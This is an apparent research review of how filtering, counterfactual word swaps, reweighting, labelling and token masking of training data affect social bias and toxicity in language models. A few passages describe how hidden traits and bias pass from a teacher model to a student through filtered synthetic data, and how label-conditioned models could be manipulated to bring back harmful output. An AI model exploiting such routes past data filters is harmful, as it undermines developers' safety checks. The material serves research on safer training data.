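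Reducing bias in the pretrained model barely changed the fine-tuned classifier's decisions. A technique that removes gender information from the model's internal representation of words reduced that bias, but after fine-tuning, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". A classifier trained without pretraining showed almost the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

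The composition of the fine-tuning data predicted the fine-tuned model's bias better than the pretrained model's bias did. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 percent higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5 percent higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent in that ratio. Yet balancing the number of men and women in each occupation made almost no difference for pretrained RoBERTa. The researchers explain that deleting biographies changes how often "she" appears in an occupation but not how the remaining biographies describe women and men.

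This need not contradict the finding by Yahia and colleagues that pretraining sets most of a model's stereotyped preferences, because the two studies measured different things. Yahia and colleagues tested which of two sentences a general-purpose model assigns a higher probability, while Steed and colleagues measured errors in a narrow task with many thousands of labelled examples. Labels can introduce a bias that the pretrained model lacked, so a good score on CrowS-Pairs doesn't show that a recruitment tool built on the model will treat applicants fairly.

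*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested whether reducing bias in one round of fine-tuning also reduces it after a second round on a new task. The first round used a training objective that penalised bias, and the second did not. The tasks were hate speech detection, toxicity detection, occupation prediction and working out whom a pronoun refers to. According to Steed and colleagues, the first round could reduce bias in the later task. Because the method used an explicit training objective, the result is only weak evidence about filtering.

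### Evidence from larger models and other filters

No published study appears to have run the three-way comparison for a social-bias filter on a model larger than Llama 3.1 8B. Yahia and colleagues tracked models of up to 13 billion parameters but did not test a bias filter. The leading models of 2026 are far larger and go through much more post-training, so results from 8-billion-parameter models may not apply to them.

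Yahia and colleagues compared 25 existing models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. For some of the datasets, a quality filter had kept only the top 10 percent of documents. The filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points on one corpus, meaning more stereotyping, and lowered it by 1.85 on another. StereoSet scores rose on both, by 2.00 and 1.00 points, so filtering for quality evidently can't replace filtering for bias.

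Some of these changes may be chance. Across ten training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed, CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 1.21 × √2 = 1.71, so a change should exceed about twice that, 3.4 points, to count as real. Of the two CrowS-Pairs changes, only the rise of 3.70 is large enough. StereoSet scores had a standard deviation of 0.84, which puts the threshold at about 2.3 points, and neither StereoSet change exceeds it. Fine-tuned copies of one model probably vary less because they share a starting point. Three or more runs per condition would show how much less.

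Removing all harmful text before pretraining can also be worse than teaching a model about it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One was trained only on safe text. The others were also given examples of refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, either from the start or after 20 or 60 percent of training. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request. The experiment tested responses to dangerous requests rather than social bias, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained on unfiltered text, so it doesn't show that filtering was worse than doing nothing.

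### How poorly bias benchmarks agree

A filter can look successful on one benchmark and harmful on another. The version of Qwen3 that Görge and colleagues fine-tuned on gender-neutral text had the best RedditBias and HONEST scores of the five versions, but by far the worst BBQ score. Yahia and colleagues found that removing Reddit from a pretraining corpus changed racial bias scores in opposite directions on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, even though both tests measure a preference for stereotyped wording. Trhlik and colleagues found only a limited positive correlation between the same two benchmarks, so they averaged them. Averaging reduces noise but can hide a disagreement that a developer should know about.

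This is partly because the tests measure different behaviour. A filter that removes insults could improve the model's score on HONEST, which measures how often its completions contain hurtful words, without changing which of two polite sentences the model rates as more probable on CrowS-Pairs.

An overall score can also hide differences between the groups it combines. Across the ten runs with different seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 3.94 points, but the score for physical appearance varied by 19.44. In the occupation test, an average over all 20 jobs would have hidden the over-correction for the female jobs.

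The result of a bias test can also depend on how the prompt signals a person's identity. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that post-training can reduce openly expressed bias while leaving less direct forms. In one study it cites, models showed little prejudice when the prompt stated a person's race, but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. This contrast was strongest in models fine-tuned with human feedback. In another study, women appeared more often in text about occupations after post-training, but the stereotypes remained, much like the result of swapping words.

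A developer should therefore choose the main test before training and base it on the model's intended use. For a recruitment tool, the developer could give all three models the same applications, changing only the applicant's gender. Some applications could state the gender, while others imply it through details such as a women's sports team. The developer can then use the standard benchmarks to check whether the filter had side effects elsewhere.

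## What is lost when text is removed

Removing documents can make a model less capable. It can also remove a much larger share of the text by or about some groups of people than others. General benchmarks may show a loss of ability, but they can easily miss the loss of a small group's text because that text may be a tiny part of the corpus.

### Toxicity filters and model ability

The most detailed test of toxicity filters comes from pretraining. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two corpora. For some models, they started with a version of C4 built without its blocklist and removed documents whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a cut-off. They then measured how often each model wrote toxic text, and fine-tuned copies of it to recognise toxic text and to answer questions.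 The table shows changes relative to the model trained on all the text.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, cut-off 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
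| Perspective, cut-off 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's blocklist | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | n/a |
| Least toxic text removed | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

Stricter filters lowered toxic output but made the models worse at recognising toxicity. Most of the loss at the strictest cut-off came from DynaHate, a collection of statements that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. The score on its hardest part fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. Each row reports a single training run, so changes of a point or less may be due to chance.

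The blocklist removed one and a half times as much text as Perspective did at a cut-off of 0.7, and reduced toxic output by about the same amount. The two filters probably remove many of the same documents. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that only 0.6 percent of documents in the published C4, which was already filtered with the blocklist, score 0.5 or more on Perspective. Filtering that version with a classifier still made the resulting models less toxic, and stricter filters tended to reduce toxicity further.

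Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the losses in question answering could come from having less text, and they did not train a control model on the same amount of unfiltered text. Their other results suggest that the kind of text matters more than the amount. Removing the least toxic 8 percent of C4 improved question answering. They also left whole sources out of the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 collections. Leaving out books, 7 percent of the text, lowered question-answering scores by 2.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for code and mathematics, which made up 19 percent of the text.

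Perspective rated books the most toxic source in the corpus because they contain a lot of swearing and sex, but a separate classifier rated their prose among the best. A toxicity filter can therefore remove well-written text on subjects that the rest of the corpus covers poorly.

### Does toxic pretraining text make later correction easier?

Some researchers go further and argue for adding toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 while keeping the amount of C4 constant, and trained each version twice with different random seeds.

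They hypothesize that because a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, rare concepts end up sharing directions with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the training text, suppressing it may also damage whatever shares its direction. In a toy network with four dimensions, the representation of a rare type of sequence overlapped less with the others as the researchers added more examples of it. In the language models, simple classifiers that read the internal activations detected toxic statements more accurately when the training text had included 4chan, by about one percentage point on average.

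The researchers then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. Steering shifts the activations away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table gives average Perspective ratings, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from two datasets.

| Correction after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
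|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the other model, but after every correction it was less toxic. General ability hardly suffered. When the researchers held the total number of tokens constant, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 31.2 percent without 4chan to 32.8 percent when 4chan made up 20 percent of the tokens. Guessing would give 25 percent, so these scores are weak evidence about more capable models.

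The advantage depends on the test as well as the method, and it is less consistent under stronger steering. Stronger steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses on web text (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

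The supervised fine-tuning row is the most relevant to someone preparing fine-tuning data. In that row, 4chan text in pretraining lowered toxicity by only about two points. The researchers fine-tuned on general instruction data that they had not screened for this experiment, so the experiment gives no reason to keep toxic examples in a fine-tuning set. If anything, the argument favours leaving toxic text in pretraining, where it helps the model represent toxicity, and removing it from the fine-tuning examples, which show the model how to respond.

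### When computing power is plentiful

Most pretraining filters aim to remove useless text rather than harmful text, and the case for them may weaken as computing power grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50.4 percent of the sample. The strictest, a full quality-filtering pipeline, kept 2.1 percent. The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version, making repeated passes over the text, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text.

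With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered sample never matched those trained on text from the four looser filters. With 330 million or more, it eventually outperformed the models trained on text from all five filters. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had shuffled. Shuffled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

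Reaching the crossover takes much more training as the corpus grows. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, but about ten passes over 10 billion, before unfiltered text gave better results than text from one of the stricter filters. The researchers extrapolate that for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, the crossover would come at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far, so filtering still helps at current levels of compute.

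None of the five filters targeted toxicity or bias, and Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not what they wrote. A model that predicts hateful text well may do better on such a measure. The researchers also expect text with wrong answers, such as repeated statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France, to remain harmful at any scale. Stereotypes are more like these wrong answers than like scrambled words, because they give a false but fluent answer to a question about a group. Training with more compute gives no obvious protection against learning them.

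### What carries over to a small fine-tuning set

These three studies varied the pretraining text, so their results apply only partly to fine-tuning. A pretrained model has usually already learned to recognise hate speech, and removing 300 hateful examples from a fine-tuning set of 10,000 is unlikely to change that. Longpre and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the effects of pretraining choices but did not eliminate them.

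The exception is a dataset whose task involves hateful text. A company training a moderation tool needs labelled examples of abuse, which a toxicity filter would delete. The same problem arises for a model that summarises court judgments on hate crimes or translates testimony from victims. For such tasks, the developer should judge each response separately from the material it responds to.

Mohri and colleagues' result is the hardest to apply to fine-tuning, because they did not study post-training. Fine-tuning resembles their setting in that the model is very large for the amount of text. But an instruction example trains a model to give a particular response to a particular request, so a bad response is closer to a wrong answer than to harmless noise. Careful selection should therefore matter more than it does for web pages.

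Unlike training from scratch, fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it already had if the new text has no examples of them, and filtering can make such gaps worse. The clearest evidence of this concerns dialect.

### Whose pages the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of C4's pages with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. They compared the pages the blocklist removed with those it kept.

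| Most likely dialect | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The blocklist removed African American English at nearly seven times the rate of White-aligned English. Only 0.07 percent of the pages in the finished corpus were in African American English, compared with about 0.11 percent before the blocklist, as estimated from the removal rate. Losing such a small part of the corpus is unlikely to affect a general benchmark. The absolute figures are rough because the model used to identify dialects was built for tweets and may misjudge longer web pages.

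Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were also more likely to be removed than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample contained offensive or sexual material, so part of the higher removal rate comes from text the list was meant to remove.

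### Fine-tuning on non-toxic text alone

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested how this kind of selection affects a model. In one arm, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on online comments that fewer than 10 percent of raters had called toxic. This experiment is more directly relevant here than the pretraining studies because it involved fine-tuning on filtered text.

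They then measured perplexity on pairs of harmless tweets, one in African American English and the other its equivalent in White-aligned English. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. Further training on non-toxic comments raised perplexity on both, but disproportionately on African American English and on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Three other techniques, which act while the model generates text, also performed worse on African American English. One of them, which steers the model with a toxicity classifier, raised perplexity 2.1-fold on White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

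Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. They rated every model except the fine-tuned one less fluent overall than the original. But like the others, the fine-tuned model strayed from the subject more often when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often names minority groups, so both the dialect and the names become associated with the toxic label. Text labelled non-toxic then contains too little of either, and further training on it makes the model lose what it had learned about them. Xu and colleagues did not test a model trained further on unselected comments, so some of the damage may come from training on comments of any kind, which are probably mostly in standard English.

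### Removal rates for men and women

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, all from August 2024. They found the names of people in the pages, looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions of these people each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

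| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list (HateBase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, cut-off 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
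| Quality, by similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, by similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed women's names at higher rates than men's. The gap was largest for the profanity classifier, which removed women's names at about four times the rate of men's. These filters removed little text overall, so their effect on the whole collection was small. The C4 blocklist, for example, lowered women's share of mentions from 21.5 percent to 21.2 percent. The stricter quality filter removed men's names at a higher rate than women's, which raised women's share to 24.7 percent.

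The overall rates don't show which women are filtered out. The harm filters removed pornographic actors more often than any other occupation among Western women, and modelling was among the most affected occupations for post-colonial women. A developer might accept losing text about pornographic actors but object to losing text about women who work as models. The method covers only people famous enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure losses for ordinary people or unnamed members of a group.

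The quality filters also kept most of the harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 percent of all mentions but 90.5 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guard models

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited more groups and more kinds of system, running four pretraining filters and three guard models over sentences from Common Crawl. They searched for words for genders and nationalities as well as people's names, so the audit also covers unnamed people. For each group, the table gives the share of sentences mentioning it that a system flagged.

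| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| HateBase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

According to the paper, these rates come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They don't apply to ordinary text, where the same blocklist removed only a few percent of mentions. The paper's description can't be entirely right, though. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions would add up to at least 100 percent, but they add up to only 77.3 percent, including 0.1 percent for a classifier not shown here. The comparison between groups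 is still informative, but the percentages themselves are hard to interpret.

The most extreme result is for sentences that mention Central America. The C4 blocklist flagged 99.3 percent of them and Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1 percent. A rate this high from a list of mostly sexual words could come from a few adult websites that repeat the same nationality. The researchers do not examine this possibility, and their confidence intervals for these rates treat sentences from the same page as independent.

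Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, agreeing on 85 percent. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters flagged. One of these, flagged by the Dolma classifier, described how doctors examine warts. The students' most common reason for keeping a sentence was its practical information, followed by its political viewpoint and its representation of a group. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5 percent does not estimate the error rate on a whole corpus.

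### Narrower lists and filters that read context

One response to these findings is to use narrower word lists. The HateBase list removed far fewer mentions than C4's blocklist and did not flag transgender people more than others. However, it removed mentions of post-colonial women at about twice the rate of mentions of Western men, so the narrower list disproportionately affected a different group. Its most frequent matches on web pages also included "married to" and "of white", which are not hateful in themselves.

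Replacing a word list with a guard model, which reads the whole sentence, does not by itself remove the disparity. All three guard models in the 2026 audit flagged text mentioning transgender people and women more often than text mentioning cisgender people and men. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard also agreed moderately well with the C4 blocklist, and better than they did with the other filters.

The audit may understate what such models can do, because Stranisci and colleagues gave them single sentences without the rest of the page and counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. A developer could supply the full document and a policy stating that naming a group or writing in its dialect is not harmful. It is unclear whether this would close the gap, and the answer may differ between datasets.

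### Measuring removal rates by group

The surest approach is to measure a filter's effect on each group before deleting anything. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that the developers of filter lists publish how often they flag text about different groups. Anyone with a fine-tuning set can make the same calculation:

removal rate for a group = documents removed that mention the group / all documents that mention it

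A high removal rate is not necessarily an error, since hateful text often names its targets. To check, people have to label the documents so that the developer can calculate the rate among harmless ones only. In an invented example, a filter would remove 300 of 10,000 documents, and no document mentions both groups.

| Documents that mention | Total | Removed | Removal rate | Harmless | Harmless and removed | Removal rate, harmless only |
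|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian people | 400 | 48 | 12.0% | 384 | 36 | 9.4% |
| Muslims | 300 | 36 | 12.0% | 266 | 6 | 2.3% |
| Neither | 9,300 | 216 | 2.3% | 9,250 | 186 | 2.0% |

The filter removes documents about Muslims and documents about gay and lesbian people at the same rate, about five times the rate for other documents. Nearly all the removed documents about Muslims are hateful, and the filter is hardly more likely to remove a harmless document about Muslims than any other document. But three-quarters of the removed documents about gay and lesbian people are harmless, perhaps because a word such as "lesbian" raises a document's score by itself, so the filter needs correcting for this group.

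At a minute each, one person could read all 700 documents about the two groups in about 12 hours, and could estimate the last row from a sample. The words that name each group can come from lists like those of Görge and colleagues. Such lists can't be used to detect the dialect of a writer who names no group, so checking for dialect requires a dialect classifier or readers who know the dialect.

The measured rate at which a filter removes harmless documents is unreliable for groups that appear rarely. If 20 harmless documents mention a group and the filter removes 2 of them, the measured rate is 10 percent, but the true rate on similar text could plausibly be from 1 to 32 percent. With so few documents, the developer can read every removed document that mentions the group and put the harmless ones back.

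## Rewriting, rebalancing or labelling text instead of removing it

A filter that evaluates documents one at a time can't correct an imbalance between groups across a dataset. It can also miss traits that pass from one model to another through harmless-looking text. Developers can instead swap words in documents, add or repeat text, label documents, or exclude parts of them from the training objective.

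### What document-by-document filtering misses

Görge and colleagues list 16 types of bias in text data. Only six, including toxicity and explicit stereotypes, can appear in a single passage. Nine exist only across a dataset, and one lies in the labels people attach to data.

Deleting text can even out how often a dataset mentions different groups, but it can remove most of the mentions. Small Heap, the dataset that Görge and colleagues cleaned, contains 16,725 mentions of Christians and only 377 of Buddhists. Cutting all five religions down to 377 mentions each would leave 1,885 of their 27,469 mentions, or 7 percent. Balancing men and women would mean deleting 60 percent of the mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed filtering methods and found few attempts to correct the under-representation that filters can worsen.

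Some traits leave no visible sign in the text. Cloud and colleagues described this "subliminal learning" in 2025, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love owls, have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same base model, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that social bias can also survive keyword and model-judge filters.

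How strongly a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks of low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect instead fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 percent of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 percent of the time. A fully fine-tuned student can still pick up the preference if it is trained on far more data.

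This matters mainly to developers who fine-tune on text written by another model, especially one from the same family, where the effect is strongest. Tracking where the text came from and testing the model that wrote it may work better than inspecting the text, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Feng and colleagues also found that the student could acquire the teacher's preference even when the teacher only helped select examples from an existing dataset. This is a reason to test the filtering model for bias too, although ordinary bias filters don't select examples in that way.

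### Swapping group words

Counterfactual augmentation replaces words for one group with words for another, so "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". In the two-sided version, the developer keeps the original sentence and adds the swapped copy. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times in a dataset and "he" follows it once, adding swapped copies gives ten of each, which removes the implicit link between nurses and women. The one-sided version replaces the original sentence with the swapped copy, which keeps the dataset the same size.

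Görge and colleagues tested two one-sided methods. The simple one changed eligible sentences with a probability of 50 percent and used grammatical tags to choose the right form of each word. The other added several checks:

1. Skip sentences with a political or historical context, identified by keywords and years, because a swap could make them false.
2. Estimate how many sentences have to change to balance the groups.
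3. Let a language model choose the new word in 80 percent of cases, and choose at random from the word list in the rest to keep some variety.
4. Have a language model check the new sentence for grammar and factual accuracy.

One person then judged samples of 100 sentences. A decision counted as correct if the method made a sound swap or rightly left the sentence alone.

| Attribute and method | Sentences changed | Representation score (before → after) | Correct decisions |
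|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, simple | 38% | 0.216 → 0.121 | 40% |
| Gender, checked | 16% | 0.216 → 0.080 | 77% |
| Age, simple | 34% | 0.355 → 0.054 | 23% |
| Age, checked | 2% | 0.355 → 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion, simple | 30% | 0.409 → 0.217 | 6% |
| Religion, checked | 6% | 0.409 → 0.378 | 46% |

Swapping works best for gender because many sentences contain a gendered pronoun even when their topic has nothing to do with gender. But writers seldom mention religion unless it is relevant. Replacing "Muslims" with "Buddhists" in "Muslims fast during Ramadan", for example, makes the sentence false. The checks prevented many such errors, but they rejected so many swaps that the balance for age and religion hardly improved. Even with the checks, fewer than half of the decisions about religion were correct.

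The 77 percent for gender includes sentences that the method rightly left alone, so the share of good sentences among those it changed could be lower. With a sample of 100, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

The representation score doesn't show which group is mentioned more, and the simple method seems to have overcorrected. Small Heap started with about 357,000 more mentions of men than of women, and the simple method changed about 190,000 sentences. If each change turned at least one mention of a man into a mention of a woman, it shifted the difference by at least two, or about 380,000 in total, which left more mentions of women than of men. The score of 0.121 then means women account for about 62 percent of mentions. This could help explain why models fine-tuned on the simple swaps wrote about women so often, whatever the job. Developers should therefore check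 the counts for each group as well as the score.

### Rewriting the swapped sentences

Swapping single words can produce stilted text, and training on it can make a model less fluent. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They swapped the gendered words in news commentary, then had a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rephrase each sentence with more context while keeping its meaning.

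The smaller model that they wanted to debias then helped to filter the results. For each rewritten sentence, the researchers sampled several rephrasings and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured uncertainty with semantic entropy, which is low when the rephrasings agree and high when they spread over several meanings:

SE = −(1/|C|) Σⱼ log p(Cⱼ | x)

Here x is the rewritten sentence, C is the set of meaning groups, and p(Cⱼ | x) is the total probability of the rephrasings in group j. A sentence with one certain meaning scores 0, and one with two equally likely meanings scores 0.69. The researchers dropped the sentences with the highest scores, for example the top 30 percent, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the rest.

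They tested five models, from BERT to Llama 3.2 1B, and report less gender bias than with ordinary swapping and no loss of language ability. However, the baselines they list don't include a model fine-tuned on the same news text without swaps, so part of the improvement could come from the fine-tuning itself. The uncertainty filter could also discard some of the most useful examples, since a biased model may find a sentence confusing because it contradicts a stereotype.

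Rewriting also gives the larger model a chance to add its own biases, as Trhlik and colleagues suspected in their test with toxic sentences.

### Repeating or adding text

Reweighting leaves the words alone and changes how much each document counts in training. With M groups and cᵢ mentions of group i, the weight that would give every group an equal share is:

wᵢ = (1/M) / (cᵢ / Σⱼcⱼ)

If a dataset contains 800 mentions of men and 200 of women, the developer can balance them by giving text about women a weight of 2.5 and text about men a weight of 0.625. The developer can then repeat or drop documents in these proportions, or multiply each document's training loss by its weight. The balance is only approximate when documents mention several groups.

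A large weight repeats the same text without adding information, and the model may memorise it. In Small Heap, text about Buddhists would need a weight of 14.6, which means showing the model the same few hundred sentences nearly 15 times. Reweighting also amplifies any hostile text about the group, so it makes sense to remove that text first.

Adding new text avoids the repetition. Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea (2022), in *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*, tested whether text written by members of a disadvantaged group reduces bias. They fine-tuned BERT on 50,000 blog posts or Reddit comments by women, and separately on the same number by men. They then measured how much more strongly each model associated men with careers and women with family. A score of zero means no difference, and each result is an average over five runs.

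| Fine-tuning text | Blogs | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Written by women | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Written by men | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Fine-tuning on women's writing produced clearly less bias than fine-tuning on men's writing from the same site, and the comparison is fair because both used the same number of examples. Compared with the original model, though, women's blogs reduced bias only very slightly, and women's Reddit comments slightly increased it. The amount of text also affected the score, which was 0.20 with 30,000 of the women's blog posts and 0.28 with 10,000.

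The results for race were less consistent. The researchers measured whether BERT associated European American names and terms with pleasant words more than African American ones. Fine-tuning on African web pages lowered the score from 0.23 to 0.14, while North American pages raised it to 0.31. With Reddit comments, the pattern reversed: African users' comments gave 0.36 and North Americans' gave 0.17. People in Africa are a poor stand-in for African Americans, so the experiment provides little evidence about how text by African American writers would affect the score. A writer's identity is evidently not enough to predict a text's effect, so new text needs the same screening as the old.

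### Labelling text

Conditional training keeps undesirable text but marks it. Korbak and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training models with 124 million parameters from scratch. They scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and the researchers supplied the "good" marker when generating from it. Its output had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained normally.

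Korbak and colleagues also trained models normally and introduced labels only for the last half or last tenth of training. These models remained far more toxic than models trained with labels from the start. Similarly, Gehman and colleagues had earlier found that labels barely helped when they continued training GPT-2. Both results suggest that labelling is a weak option for someone who only controls a short fine-tuning run.

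Labels can describe a document's source instead of its harmfulness. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web source in front of it during pretraining. When the researchers supplied Wikipedia's address at generation time, the model wrote less toxic text. The address also reduced toxicity in a model trained without source labels, but not as much. This approach needs no toxicity classifier, although a reputable source can still contain stereotypes.

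In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers added a newly invented marker to the training text but never trained the model to produce it. The model was markedly safer than an otherwise identical one that learned to produce the marker, and the researchers don't yet know why. They tested for broad misalignment after fine-tuning on risky advice, so we don't know whether the method also reduces social bias.

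The main objection to labelling is that the model still learns to write the bad text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* that someone with a copy of the model could manipulate the labels to bring that behaviour back. This is a serious concern for a developer who plans to publish a model's parameters.

### Masking tokens instead of dropping documents

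Token masking lets a model read a passage without learning to write it. The developer flags individual tokens and leaves them out of the training loss:

loss = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The mask mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. Flagged tokens stay in the text, so the model still uses them to predict what follows. If a reply quotes a racist claim to rebut it, the developer can mask the quotation and train the model on the rebuttal, whereas a document filter has to keep or remove both.

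The largest test concerned medical knowledge rather than bias. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge such as biology. They either masked the medical tokens or both masked them and replaced them with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

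The advantage of placeholders over document filtering grew with model size. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. On two medical exams, models trained on filtered text scored around chance, but they did not do noticeably worse in other subjects.

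These results may not carry over to bias. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, while "women are bad drivers" expresses a stereotype by combining ordinary words. The goals also differ, because Rathi and Radford wanted a model that knew little about medicine, whereas a less biased model should still recognise a stereotype when a user writes one.

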